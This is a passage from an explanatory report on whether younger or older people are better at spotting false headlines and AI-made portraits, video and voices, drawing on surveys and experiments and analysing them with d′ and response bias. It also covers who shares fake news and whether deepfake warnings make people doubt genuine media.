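In April 2023, the polling company YouGov gave the test to 1,516 American adults. Those aged 45 and over averaged 15 correct answers and younger adults averaged 12, while guessing would average 10. The difference was larger between the youngest and oldest adults. Among people aged 18 to 29, 11% got more than 16 headlines right and 36% got 10 or fewer. Among those aged 65 and over, the figures were 36% and 9%.

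YouGov also published separate averages for real and fake headlines, from which d′ and c can be estimated for each group.

| | Aged 18 to 44 | Aged 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Real headlines judged correctly, out of 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Fake headlines judged correctly, out of 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Estimated d′ | 0.51 | 1.37 |
| Estimated c | 0 | −0.16 |

The difference in d′ matches what Sultan and colleagues found, but the difference in c goes the other way. In YouGov's data, the older group leaned towards belief and the younger group leaned neither way. YouGov suggests that younger Americans may suspect misinformation where there is none. The estimates are rough because YouGov rounded its averages to whole headlines, and the difference in c could disappear if the unrounded averages were less favourable.

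The choice of headlines may explain why the two sources disagree. Many of the real headlines in the test report opinion polls or minor business news, and they appear without the outlet's name, so someone who doesn't know the story has little reason to accept it. For example, only 55% of adults under 45 thought the real headline "Hyatt Will Remove Small Bottles from Hotel Bathrooms" was true, compared with 72% of older adults.

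Younger adults' suspicion was uneven, though. The fake headline "The Corporate Media Is Controlled by the Military-Industrial Complex" fooled 42% of them and 20% of older adults, and one about officials manipulating stock prices fooled 51% of younger adults and 41% of older adults. A third conspiracy headline, about genetic engineering, fooled the two groups almost equally. Doubting ordinary news while believing that powerful people are hiding something is closer to cynicism than to a uniformly high c. But this interpretation rests on a few headlines, and YouGov did not measure cynicism.

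The test later went online for anyone to take. *Profiling misinformation susceptibility* (Kyrychenko, Koo and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results from 66,242 people in 24 countries. Generation Z (people born from 1997 to 2012) scored lowest, even after the researchers allowed for gender, education and politics, according to Dolan's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds* (2025). Generation Z averaged 16.42 out of 20, while the older generations were nearly level, with 17.58 for Millennials, 17.86 for Generation X and 17.84 for Baby Boomers (ASIS International, *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?*).

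The sample is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the participants were not typical. They found the test, which was available only in English, through press releases, social media, universities and word of mouth. About 79% called themselves liberal to some degree and only 7% conservative. American participants averaged 17.64, whereas the Americans in YouGov's sample, which YouGov weighted to match the population, averaged 13, so the people who chose to take the test were evidently much better at it than most. If older volunteers came because they follow the news and younger ones because a lecturer or friend sent them the link, recruitment could produce part of the generational gap.

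Education also complicates the comparison between generations, and adjusting for it does not fully solve the problem. Volunteers with a high-school education or less scored 16.35 and those with graduate degrees 17.92, a slightly larger gap than the one between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring generations. Many members of Generation Z were still studying, and a statistical model that matches people by qualification treats a 20-year-old halfway through a degree like a 50-year-old who dropped out.

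### Knowing one's own limits

Generation Z judged its own ability more accurately than other generations did. Participants rated how well they could tell real news from fake on a five-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". In every generation, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, and this link was strongest in Generation Z, whose members were also less confident than older people. UBC Psychology's *Who is most likely to fall for fake news?* describes them as "quite accurate in predicting their poor performance".

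This is encouraging, because people who know that they judge headlines badly have a reason to look for help. However, one general self-rating cannot show that their confidence is calibrated. A strong link may also be easier to find in Generation Z because older volunteers scored so close to full marks. When nearly everyone gets 17 or 18 out of 20, scores differ too little for self-ratings to track them closely, even among people who know themselves well.

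A Polish survey found similar modesty among young adults, though it reflects less well on them. Science in Poland's *Study finds many Poles struggle to recognize disinformation on social media* describes a December 2025 survey of 850 adults by NASK, a Polish research institute, and an association of media professionals. Among people aged 18 to 24, 58% had "no opinion" on whether content they saw was true or false, and 44% were unsure whether misleading content had ever fooled them. Among those over 65, 29% said they could not recognise false content. Only 3% of this older group said it misled them, while 10% of the younger group said it frequently did.

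These answers are opinions about ability, which NASK did not check with a headline test. A representative sample of 850 adults also probably includes fewer than 100 people aged 18 to 24. Someone who answers "no opinion" may be a careful person who knows the task is hard and might check a suspicious post, or someone who has given up and would not. Michał Marek, who leads NASK's analysis of external threats, cautioned that people who feel sure they can spot disinformation may be wrong, so older Poles' confidence is not evidence of skill either.

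### What headline tests reward

Headline tests measure news knowledge along with judgement. One real headline in the MIST, "International Relations Experts and US Public Agree: America Is Less Respected Globally", dates from 2018. A 20-year-old who took the test in 2023 was about 15 when it appeared. Another says that about a quarter of large American newspapers laid off staff in 2018. Someone who was an adult then may remember the news, or at least the mood of the time, while a younger person has to guess. In 2023, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the headline about America's standing, although it had appeared under Donald Trump. YouGov did not show participants the dates.

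Knowledge is a legitimate part of judgement, since a person who knows a lot about politics will also be harder to fool about politics in daily life. But older people's advantage on these tests may not extend to fake videos on subjects they know little about, such as an online game or a young musician. To find out whether young people judge worse, researchers would need headlines on subjects that both age groups follow, along with some that favour each group.

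The tests also leave out much of what people use when they read news. In the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled, participants judged news better when they could see the source, whereas Pfänder and Altay found no reliable difference between studies that showed sources and those that didn't. The MIST shows no sources, so it can't measure whether young people know which accounts to trust.

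Time online may partly explain young adults' lower scores. In YouGov's survey, 30% of people who spent up to two hours a day online for fun were in the top group, compared with 15% of those who spent nine hours or more. Young adults spent more time online, but the survey cannot show whether age or time online lowered their scores, or whether people who know less about news use the internet differently.

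Research on young adults alone removes some of this confusion. *Understanding Susceptibility to Misinformation in Young Adulthood* reports on 1,980 people aged 18 to 34 who took the MIST. Those who used social media more were worse at telling real news from false, but while people who posted and reacted more did worse, those who mostly browsed did better. Long hours among unreliable posts are therefore not equally bad for everyone, although people with poor judgement may be more inclined to post.

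It is less clear that AI authorship matters. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, showed people in 27 European countries eight short headlines about the war in Ukraine. AI wrote four and people wrote four, and half of each set were false. Participants rated the false headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them, but it made little difference whether a person or an AI had written them. Their research group's summary, *New publication by Ádám Stefkovics and Dömötör Gere* (CSS-RECENS, 2026), highlights differences by cognitive reflection (the habit of questioning a first answer), ideology and trust, but not by age. For short text, then, findings about human-written falsehoods probably apply to AI-written ones. Pictures and video may be different, as the next section discusses.

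### Who shares false news

The age pattern in experiments where people judge headlines reverses in the best-known study of what people post. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (*Less than you think*, 2019) surveyed Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign and asked those on Facebook for permission to see their posts. They matched the posts of 1,191 people to their survey answers and counted links to websites that journalists and academics had identified as publishers of fake news.

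More than 90% of these people had shared no such links. People over 65 shared an average of 0.75, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. After the researchers adjusted for ideology, education and the total number of links each person posted, those over 65 shared nearly seven times as many as those aged 18 to 29. Age did not predict how much people shared from serious news outlets, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a general tendency to post news.

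The "nearly seven times" estimate is imprecise. Only 101 people shared any fake-news links and only 13 shared five or more, so a few heavy users can change the average a great deal. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.5 to nearly 30. With a different list of fake-news sites, the ratio was between three and four. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. About half of the Facebook users in the survey declined to share their data, and the researchers could not see posts that people had already deleted.

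*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024), a later study with far more data, followed 664,391 registered American voters on Twitter from August to November 2020. It found that 2,107 of them (0.3%) posted 80% of the links to fake-news sites. These "supersharers" were 58 years old on average, 17 years older than the average voter in the sample and 5 years older than people who shared fake news in more ordinary amounts. Of the supersharers, 64% were Republicans. Three-quarters of their posts were retweets, and the study found no sign that most of them used software to post automatically.

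Studies that do not start from voters can find quite different people among the heaviest sharers. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) found that the accounts that spread the most included political pundits, unreliable media outlets and influencers. For a media outlet, the age of whoever runs the account hardly matters. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues add that ordinary voters who share heavily also reach large audiences. About 5% of the voters in their sample followed a supersharer, and supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to the average follower from the accounts they followed.

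Such concentration means that an older group's average can be high while most of its members never post a false story. Typical older adults may be both better judges of news and careful sharers, with a small minority accounting for the group's higher rate of sharing false stories.

Older people do not share more fake news in every study. In *Ability of detecting and willingness to share fake news*, large surveys in Germany and the United Kingdom found that younger respondents shared it more often, mostly by accident. Differences in country, topic or method could each explain the contrast with the 2016 Facebook findings. Method does matter, because people do not always share what they say they would. In *Who shares fake news on social media?*, far fewer people in six African countries shared a false article about a vaccine on Facebook than had said they would. Still, 13.8% shared it, compared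 with the 8.5% of Americans who posted any fake-news links in the study by Guess and colleagues. About two-thirds of the African sharing was accidental.

The records that link age to what people posted are American, from Facebook in 2016 and Twitter in 2020, before the public could use image generators. Marek of NASK says that TikTok is the main source of misleading content for young Poles and Facebook for those over 50, but that describes what they see, not what they share. Comparable records for TikTok, Instagram or Snapchat are hard to find. People on those platforms often spread a video by liking it, commenting on it or sending it privately, and a count of posted links would miss all three. The finding that the young share least may therefore be true only of links.

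### How better judges can share more

If people post only items they believe, the number of falsehoods a person shares is n × F × p, where n is the number of false items they come across, F is the fraction they accept and p is the chance that they post an item they believe. In YouGov's survey, younger adults accepted about 40% of the fake headlines and older adults about 30%. If n and p were the same for both groups, this difference in judgement would lead older adults to share a quarter fewer falsehoods. For older adults to share seven times as many, their n × p would have to be about nine times that of younger adults. Even a threefold difference would require it to be four times as large.

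These figures combine a 2023 survey with posts from 2016, so the exact numbers are only illustrative. But differences in judgement like those found in headline tests are small compared with the differences in exposure and posting that the sharing data imply.

Exposure may explain much of the age gap in sharing false stories. Guess and colleagues could not see what appeared in people's feeds, and older users may have seen more false stories because their friends posted more of them or because publishers targeted them. In YouGov's survey, 66% of people aged 65 and over said they saw false or misleading information online every day, compared with 37% of those under 30. But older people may also be better at noticing falsehoods, which could explain the difference.

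Motives affect what people share. In *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, Twitter users who thought their followers shared their politics posted far more news that favored their side, at least from real news outlets. Older people take part in politics more, which Baribi-Bartov and colleagues mention as a possible reason supersharers are older. But they add that nobody yet knows what motivates supersharers. Some may be campaigning, some may want to mislead, and others may believe what they share.

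Another possible explanation is attention. Experimenters ask participants whether a headline is accurate, which prompts them to think about accuracy. Facebook users are not asked, so an older person with excellent judgement might seldom use it while scrolling. The supersharers' reliance on retweets is consistent with a habit that needs little thought, but also with deliberate campaigning.

Guess and colleagues propose two further explanations. People now over 60 came to the internet late and may lack the skills to recognise dubious websites, especially if they take a friend's endorsement as a sign of quality. Older people's better headline scores are consistent with this, because headline tests don't involve inspecting a website or working out why a post reached them. Memory may also decline with age in ways that make repeated falsehoods more convincing. *One Dose Is Not Enough* adds that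 older people may have trouble remembering where they heard a claim. A test that shows each headline once would hardly detect this. Sultan and colleagues found that familiar headlines seemed much truer to people, but only six of their studies measured familiarity, and they did not report whether it affected older people more.

Finally, the good judges and the heavy sharers may be different people. Older adults who volunteer for online experiments are probably better at judging news than others their age, and the heaviest sharers are a tiny minority who might never appear in an experiment. To test this, researchers would have to give the same people a headline test and examine their posts.

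These explanations make different predictions about people who are 20 now and will turn 65 in 2071.

| Why older people share more false links | What to expect when today's 20-year-olds are 65 |
|---|---|
| False stories reach them more often | Sharing depends on whom publishers and platforms target by then |
| They care more about politics | Sharing rises as this generation ages |
| They rarely think about accuracy while scrolling | Sharing stays high wherever reposting takes one tap, unless platforms prompt people to think |
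| They came to the internet late | Sharing falls, unless a newer technology catches this generation out in the same way |
| Memory declines with age | Sharing rises, most of all where false claims recur |

The gap in judgement could also come from either age or generation. If older adults judge better because they have learned more about the world, today's young adults will catch up without training. If they judge better because they grew up with newspapers and evening bulletins, people who get their news from short videos may not. Future researchers could give the MIST to people who are 20 now when they reach 45. By then its 2018 headlines would give no advantage to anyone under 40, so the researchers would need to update the real headlines without making the test easier or harder.

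The two kinds of change could also combine badly. If today's young people get no better at telling true news from false but pick up their elders' interest in politics and habit of reposting, they would spread more falsehoods than either age group does now. They would spread fewer if their knowledge grows with age and their early experience of the internet protects them from its worst habits.

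## Are young people better at spotting AI-made images and video?

Adults in their twenties are better than older adults at telling whether a picture came from a camera or an AI tool, though they are worse at judging headlines. Their advantage is clearest for portraits. People generally do much worse with video than with pictures, and there is little evidence on age differences for video.

### Portraits of strangers

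For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) ran an online game from August 2025 to January 2026. Players saw 20 portraits one at a time, half of them real, and answered "REAL" or "AI" for each. To make the AI portraits, the researchers gave 70 photographs of real faces to OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. Each generator described each photograph, then made a new portrait from its own description. The 1,664 players in the analysis were 20 to 69 years old and got 85.2% right on average.

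Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age on phones and by 0.23 points on computers. For players 40 years apart in age, that is a difference of about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. Small screens may hide the details that reveal a fake, especially from older players. Eyesight is probably not the whole explanation, because among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points below men, a gap that did not appear among players under 50. Players also chose their own device, and few computer users were over 40.

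Kim and Kim asked players how often they were exposed to AI, from "never" to "daily", and how confident they were at detecting AI images. Among phone users, both exposure and confidence correlated with higher accuracy (0.25 and 0.41, respectively), and older players reported less of both. The researchers then used a mediation model to estimate how much of the link between age and accuracy could be explained by exposure and confidence. Together, the two accounted for just over a fifth of the link, and confidence made up about three-quarters of that share.

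Exposure accounted for only about 5% of the link between age and accuracy. This only weakly supports the idea that young adults do better because they see more AI-made material, although one five-point question is a crude measure of exposure. The confidence result is also hard to interpret. Players rated their confidence after judging the 20 portraits, so some may have felt confident because they found the game easy, whereas the model treats confidence as a cause of accuracy.

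Accuracy alone cannot show whether young adults recognised the fakes or just called more portraits fake. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguished these possibilities by calculating d′ (the ability to tell real from fake) and c (the bias toward one answer) from the public version of the same data.

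| Age | Players | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30–39 | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40–49 | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50–59 | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60–69 | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

The average response bias (c) was near zero in every age group, so players made about as many mistakes on real portraits as on AI-made ones. This implies that people in their twenties rejected about 12% of the real photographs, and people in their sixties about 34%. Young adults caught more fakes and rejected fewer real photographs, whereas blanket distrust would have led them to reject more.

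However, every player saw an even mix of real and fake portraits, so the game cannot show whether people in their twenties would be less doubtful where fakes are rare. Suppose only 50 portraits in 1,000 were AI-made and they kept the same standard. They would catch about 44 of the 50 but also reject about 109 genuine photographs, so only 29% of the portraits they called fake would be fake. For people in their sixties, the figure would be 9%. By the formula in the first section, someone with a d′ of 2.33 would make the fewest errors at that rate with a c of about −1.3, a strong lean towards belief.

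In the table, people in their thirties did almost as well as people in their twenties. Childhood contact with AI images cannot explain either group's skill, because when image generators opened to the public in 2022, the youngest players were about 17 and those in their thirties were at least 26.

The players were volunteers who came through social media and online communities, and older people who join such a game may differ from others their age. But young adults also did best in a study with paid participants. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 524 adults to judge faces from one of five generators. Before any training, those aged 18 to 24 were more accurate than the older groups.

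### How AI models did on the same portraits

Kim and colleagues also gave 198 of the portraits to 19 AI models that can interpret images. Like the human players, each model first saw four labelled examples. In June 2026, the best of 14 models scored about 87%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. Of the five models added in July, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol scored 92.8%. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified all 132 AI-made portraits but scored only 88.6% because it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI-made.

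The paper's title also says that the models have not overtaken people in "calibration", meaning the balance between the two kinds of error. Kim and colleagues give a lean towards answering "AI" a negative c, but the sign is reversed here so that a positive c again means a lean towards rejection. On this scale, the models ranged from −1.45 to 1.10, while every human age group stayed near zero. The July leaders, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-fable-5, had a higher d′ (3.13 and 3.41) than any human age group, but their c values were −0.44 and 0.97.

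According to the formula for the best c, claude-fable-5's lean would suit a setting where about 96% of portraits are AI-made, and gpt-5.6-sol's a setting where about 20% are. gpt-5.6-sol's lean may therefore be more sensible than the neutral human one for ordinary photographs online.

Most of the June models were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. The average confidence of gpt-5.6-sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and claude-fable-5 was slightly underconfident. But when the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the portraits.

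### Video and voices

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people aged 18 to 70 the same 36 silent clips, half of them real and half made with one of three AI techniques. Text-to-video makes a clip from a written description, image-to-video animates a still picture, and outpainting extends a real video beyond its original frame. Participants were right 60% of the time. They correctly identified 64% of the real clips, 79% of the image-to-video clips, 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the text-to-video clips.

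Participants in Sarfraz and colleagues' study leaned slightly towards believing that clips were real, although the paper concludes that people are biased towards assuming clips are synthetic. Each technique supplied six clips, so averaging across techniques shows that participants recognised 57% of the AI-made clips and accepted the other 43% as real. The proportion of real clips judged real (H) is 0.64, and the proportion of AI-made clips judged real (F) is 0.43. Since z(0.64) is 0.36 and z(0.43) is −0.18, d′ is about 0.5 and c is about −0.1, a small bias towards belief. Participants answered "AI" to 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI-made ones, or 46.5% of all clips.

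The conclusion does fit one kind of clip, nature footage, where participants called about 52% of the genuine clips AI-made. Viewers who associate AI video with beautiful landscapes may have learned to doubt real footage of them.

Participants were also worse at detecting the newest technique, text-to-video, than the average suggests. They accepted 57% of the text-to-video clips, which were made with Google's Veo 3, and 64% of the real clips, so their d′ for text-to-video was only about 0.2. Outpainted clips are difficult for a different reason. The middle of the frame is genuine, so someone who answers "real" is partly right, but the study counts the answer as an error.

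*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, used everyday scenes such as cooking and exercise. In November 2025, 973 American adults each judged 18 silent clips, half of them AI-made with Veo 3, OpenAI's Sora 2 or Midjourney. They were right 62.5% of the time. Older participants were less accurate than younger ones.

Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, tested only younger adults. Their 195 participants in Singapore were aged 21 to 40, and nearly nine in ten were 30 or younger. Each watched two real videos and two deepfakes of public figures, with sound. Overall, participants correctly identified 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes. The table compares the three studies, with d′ and c calculated from the pooled answers.

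| Study | Real clips accepted | AI-made clips accepted | d′ | c | Answers of "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 64% | 43% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 46.5% |
| Xue and colleagues | 63% | 38% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 49% |
| Chen and Goh | 79% | 28% | 1.4 | −0.1 | 47% |

None of the three groups leaned towards doubting video in general. The young adults in Singapore had the highest d′, but this does not show that youth helped, because the clips were different. Deepfakes of well-known people taken from YouTube may be easier to spot than new clips of strangers. Chen and Goh also tested nobody over 40 for comparison.

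Being young and familiar with AI does not guarantee that someone can spot deepfakes. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), over half of the 271 participants were aged 25 to 34 and 73% had used AI tools, but the participants did poorly on the best deepfakes.

AI-made voices may be even harder to spot. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports that people in a large cross-country study by Frank and colleagues were often no better than chance at recognising AI-made images, audio and text. Sarfraz and colleagues cite research by Barrington, Cooper and Farid in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. It is unclear whether younger listeners do better.

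### How sure people feel

The young adults in Chen and Goh's study were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos (3.56 and 3.57 out of 5), but they judged the deepfakes less accurately. Chen and Goh also report a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.32 for deepfakes and 0.24 for real videos. These figures overstate the miscalibration because each person judged only two videos of each kind. Someone who is always 75% sure and right 75% of the time would show an average error of about 0.28 on two videos by chance.

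Xue and colleagues found that accuracy fell more with age than people's ratings of their own ability did. People who used AI tools more were better at the task but also more overconfident. The lowest scorers got 45% but had expected 59%. Part of that gap is luck, since chance alone would produce roughly two-thirds of the variation in scores on an 18-clip test.

Overconfidence may matter most when people accept a fake. Participants who were more confident than accurate were more inclined to call clips human-made. When they thought a clip was human-made, overconfident participants were also more willing to share it with family or friends.

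Generation Z was unusually realistic about its ability to judge headlines, but young Americans may be less realistic about pictures. The Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. Dozier (2026) reports in *Gen Z's Ability to Detect AI Is Far Lower Than You'd Expect* that the poll also showed participants two pairs of headshots, one from the photo library Adobe Stock and the other made with Google's Nano Banana 2. Most young voters were confident they could detect AI content, but 80% of them "could identify AI images only 50 percent of the time".

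This wording is ambiguous, and Dozier does not explain how participants gave their answers, so it is unclear whether young voters did better than guessing. Dozier also gives no figure for older voters, so the result does not show whether young voters still outperformed them.

Dozier suggests that clumsy AI videos may make young people overconfident, because people notice the absurd fakes and conclude that fakes are easy to spot, while the convincing ones go unnoticed. In July 2025, many viewers thought a fake video of animals bouncing on a trampoline was real. It looked like home security footage and drew 244 million views on TikTok.

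### Visual familiarity and knowledge of the world

The portrait game rewards familiarity with how photographs and AI images look. Knowing about politics or remembering the news of 2018, which can help in the headline tests, does not help with a portrait of a stranger. Players who said they had judged by texture, such as that of skin, were more accurate. After Kim and colleagues removed faulty questionnaire responses and adjusted for age, sex and device, texture was the only listed visual clue still associated with higher accuracy, by about four points. Correct answers also came faster for AI-made portraits than for real ones, which suggests that many fakes had a flaw people could notice at a glance.

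A headline on its own has no visual detail to inspect, so readers must rely on what they know, which probably favours older people. A person could therefore be good at judging headlines and poor at spotting AI-made images or video, or the reverse. But the evidence for this age contrast comes from different people taking different tests. To confirm it, researchers would need to give both tests to the same young and old participants.

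Viewers can use both skills on videos of public figures, by looking for visual flaws and asking whether the person would say such a thing. Older viewers might therefore do better with a fake speech by a politician they have followed for decades than with a stranger's portrait. In Chen and Goh's study, participants who combined several kinds of clue, especially if these included prior knowledge, tended to recognise real videos more often, but combining clues made no reliable difference for deepfakes.

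Skill at spotting visual flaws can also mislead people about whether a claim is true. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, showed American adults an educational video about viruses. Viewers found the message less credible when the researchers laid a faint, slightly mistimed copy of the picture over the original, or when they replaced the presenter's face or voice with a synthetic one, even though the script was the same. People who treat visual flaws as signs of falsehood will doubt accurate information in a poor recording and may trust a false claim in a polished one.

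### How long the lead could last

Newer generators do not always make more convincing faces. Before training, participants in Guo and colleagues' study judged one face at a time and were right 57% of the time with StyleGAN2 (2020), 65% with its 2021 successor, 72% with a 2023 generator, 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) and 78% with OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025). The older generators left small flaws in hair or skin texture, whereas the newer ones often made faces that looked too perfect. If developers corrected this, young people could lose a clue they have learned to use.

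Harder fakes may at first widen the age gap. In the portrait game, ChatGPT-4o's portraits were harder to spot than Imagen 3's, and on phones accuracy fell by 0.76 points per year of age for ChatGPT-4o's portraits, compared with 0.48 for Imagen 3's. But the gap would disappear if nobody could tell fakes from real images. With a c of zero, the d′ values in the table imply a gap of about 21 points between people in their twenties and sixties. If better generators halved everyone's d′, the gap would shrink to about 13 points, and if they cut it to a tenth, to about 3. These projections assume that d′ falls by the same proportion at every age, which may not happen.

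Test scores also depend heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised 76% of AI images on average, but the figure for a single image ranged from 32% to 99%. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used only difficult cases, including carefully selected Midjourney pictures. Visitors to the test's website were right 54% of the time and improved little over repeated attempts. Comparing such averages across years cannot show whether people are falling behind the generators, because harder pictures from the same generator produce lower scores.

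Training can help people spot AI-made images, at least those with current flaws. Guo and colleagues taught some participants the typical flaws of one generator and others a general list covering all five. General training made people more likely to reject real photographs in three of the five groups, and it lowered overall accuracy on single Stable Diffusion faces by 6.8 points. Training on Stable Diffusion's flaws raised that accuracy by 8 points, and generator-specific training did not reliably increase mistakes on real photographs in any group. Among the 342 people who returned five months later, accuracy had not fallen significantly. But outside a study, viewers rarely know which generator made a picture, so they rarely know which flaws to look for.

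General training does not always increase doubt. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, a short course raised the accuracy of 32 intelligence analysts from 72% to about 81%, mainly because they mistook fewer real images for fakes. Their accuracy on real images rose by an estimated 14 points, but with so few analysts the true gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 28.

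Today's young adults may also lose their advantage as they age, and they eventually will if older adults do worse because of declining eyesight or attention. If older adults do worse because they are less familiar with digital images, today's young adults may keep some of their advantage, provided that what they know still applies to images made decades from now.

Children are almost absent from this research. Kim and Kim excluded everyone under 20, and among the other studies that report ages, only Langer and colleagues included children, aged 6 to 10. They used older generators, so their study does not show how children would do with current ones. It also does not show when, between the ages of 10 and 20, people acquire the skill that young adults display. The newest generator in any of these tests is Nano Banana 2, which the Yale pollsters used in March 2026, so young adults' lead has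 not been tested against the generators of late 2026.

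## Does exposure to fakes make people doubt what is real?

According to the spillover hypothesis, fakes also lower people's belief in genuine material. A teenager who has just learned that one video was AI-made may be too suspicious of the next one, even though it is real. How someone treats the rest of a feed doesn't depend only on how well they can spot fakes.

People could start to doubt real media when they see a fake, when they hear that fakes are common, or when they see labels on some items and draw conclusions about the unlabelled ones. Some experiments measure belief in a particular genuine item, while others measure trust in "the news" or "the media" as a whole. General trust can fall while judgements of individual items stay the same.

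### Seeing fakes

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reviews research on deepfakes, which are AI-made videos in which people appear to say or do things they never did. It lists eight studies in which deepfakes measurably affected beliefs, but only two concern beliefs about authentic information. In one, by Ahmed and colleagues, seeing deepfakes of public figures changed how people viewed real information about the same figures.

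An early experiment by Vaccari and Chadwick, published in 2020, used a deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump, which the comedian Jordan Peele had voiced as a warning about the technology. The experiment divided 2,005 British adults into three groups. Two saw only a short clip ending with the insult, and the third saw the full video, in which Peele appears and reveals the trick. About 15 to 17% of each group believed that Obama had said it. But 35 to 37% of those who saw a short clip were unsure whether he had, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

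People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less. Vaccari and Chadwick estimated that the short clips lowered trust by 0.015 points on a four-point scale by making people uncertain. The clips' remaining effect on trust was slightly positive, so trust fell by about 0.01 points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. Every group in the experiment saw a deepfake, and nobody judged a genuine video. People who learned they had seen a fake were less confused than those who did not learn this.

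In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2023) asked 2,735 Americans to judge about 18 headlines each, of which 17, 33, 50, 66 or 83% were false. The 2023 version's title ended with "Fuels Skepticism in News Judgment", but the published version's title ends with "Fuels Overconfidence". According to the published abstract, reprinted in Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care's *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust* (2025), a higher share of false headlines lowered participants' trust in the news and made them more overconfident in their ability to tell true from false. It did not change that ability or how accurate they thought the headlines were.

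This design tests whether people adjust their doubt to the base rate of false headlines, and they seem not to have. They probably had some sign of the difference, because a reader as accurate as the Americans in Sultan and colleagues' review would judge about 38% of the headlines false in the set with the fewest false ones and 61% in the set with the most. Given that reader's d′, the criterion c that produces the fewest errors would rise from about −1.7 to about 1.7. The participants instead trusted "the news" less, although the researchers had chosen the mixture and it was not evidence about news outlets in general.

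*Misinformation in action* combined surveys with browsing records and found that exposure to fake news was linked to lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both parties. But among moderates and conservatives, it was linked to higher confidence in political institutions, so people who saw more fake news did not distrust everything. According to Rutgers' *"Fake News" Lowers Trust in Mainstream Media Across Party Lines, Study Finds*, 3,000 Americans answered surveys in October and November 2018, but only 227 let researchers record their browsing. This evidence is observational, and some readers may have picked up criticism of mainstream media from fake news sites without learning that the stories were false.

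### Hearing that fakes are common

The clearest evidence of spillover comes from experiments on warnings. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two, both run in 2020. In the first, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of the same speech. Half of each group also saw a warning above the clip that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

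Participants used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake. The warning raised this rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording, and the two increases did not differ significantly. Participants could not tell the two versions apart with or without the warning, so in the terms of the first section, the warning raised c but not d′.

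The second experiment used a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect abortion rights. Ternovski and colleagues analysed answers from 1,925 people who knew Romney's party and might therefore find the clip surprising. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. Those who had read the warning were also 14 percentage points less likely to say that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion.

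However, a warning above a video may make viewers suspect that particular video, even if it mentions only deepfakes in general. Those viewers are responding to evidence from the experimenters, and they may not doubt the next clip they see elsewhere. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge that people usually learn about deepfakes from the news, often long before they watch a given video.

Later experiments on general warnings have given different results. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports three experiments in which people watched a deepfake of someone apparently admitting guilt. A general warning that deepfakes exist did not make them more likely to say that the video was fake, but it did make them think the person was less likely to be guilty, apparently because they gave the video less weight. These experiments used only deepfakes,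 but viewers who cannot tell a deepfake from a genuine confession would probably discount both.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an experiment with a deepfake of a supposed witness. A warning made people rate the video as less reliable, and the drop was larger when the researchers presented the witness as highly credible. If genuine testimony works the same way, a warning would reduce trust most in the witnesses who most deserve it. Part of the difference may be that credible witnesses' ratings start higher and have more room to drop.

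A warning can also make people doubt a particular source. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found that most news coverage of misinformation blames social media. In two experiments, such coverage lowered people's trust in news on social media but raised their trust in print news. Readers of this coverage learn where falsehoods are common, whereas the message Ternovski and colleagues used named no place or source.

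### Seeing labels on some items

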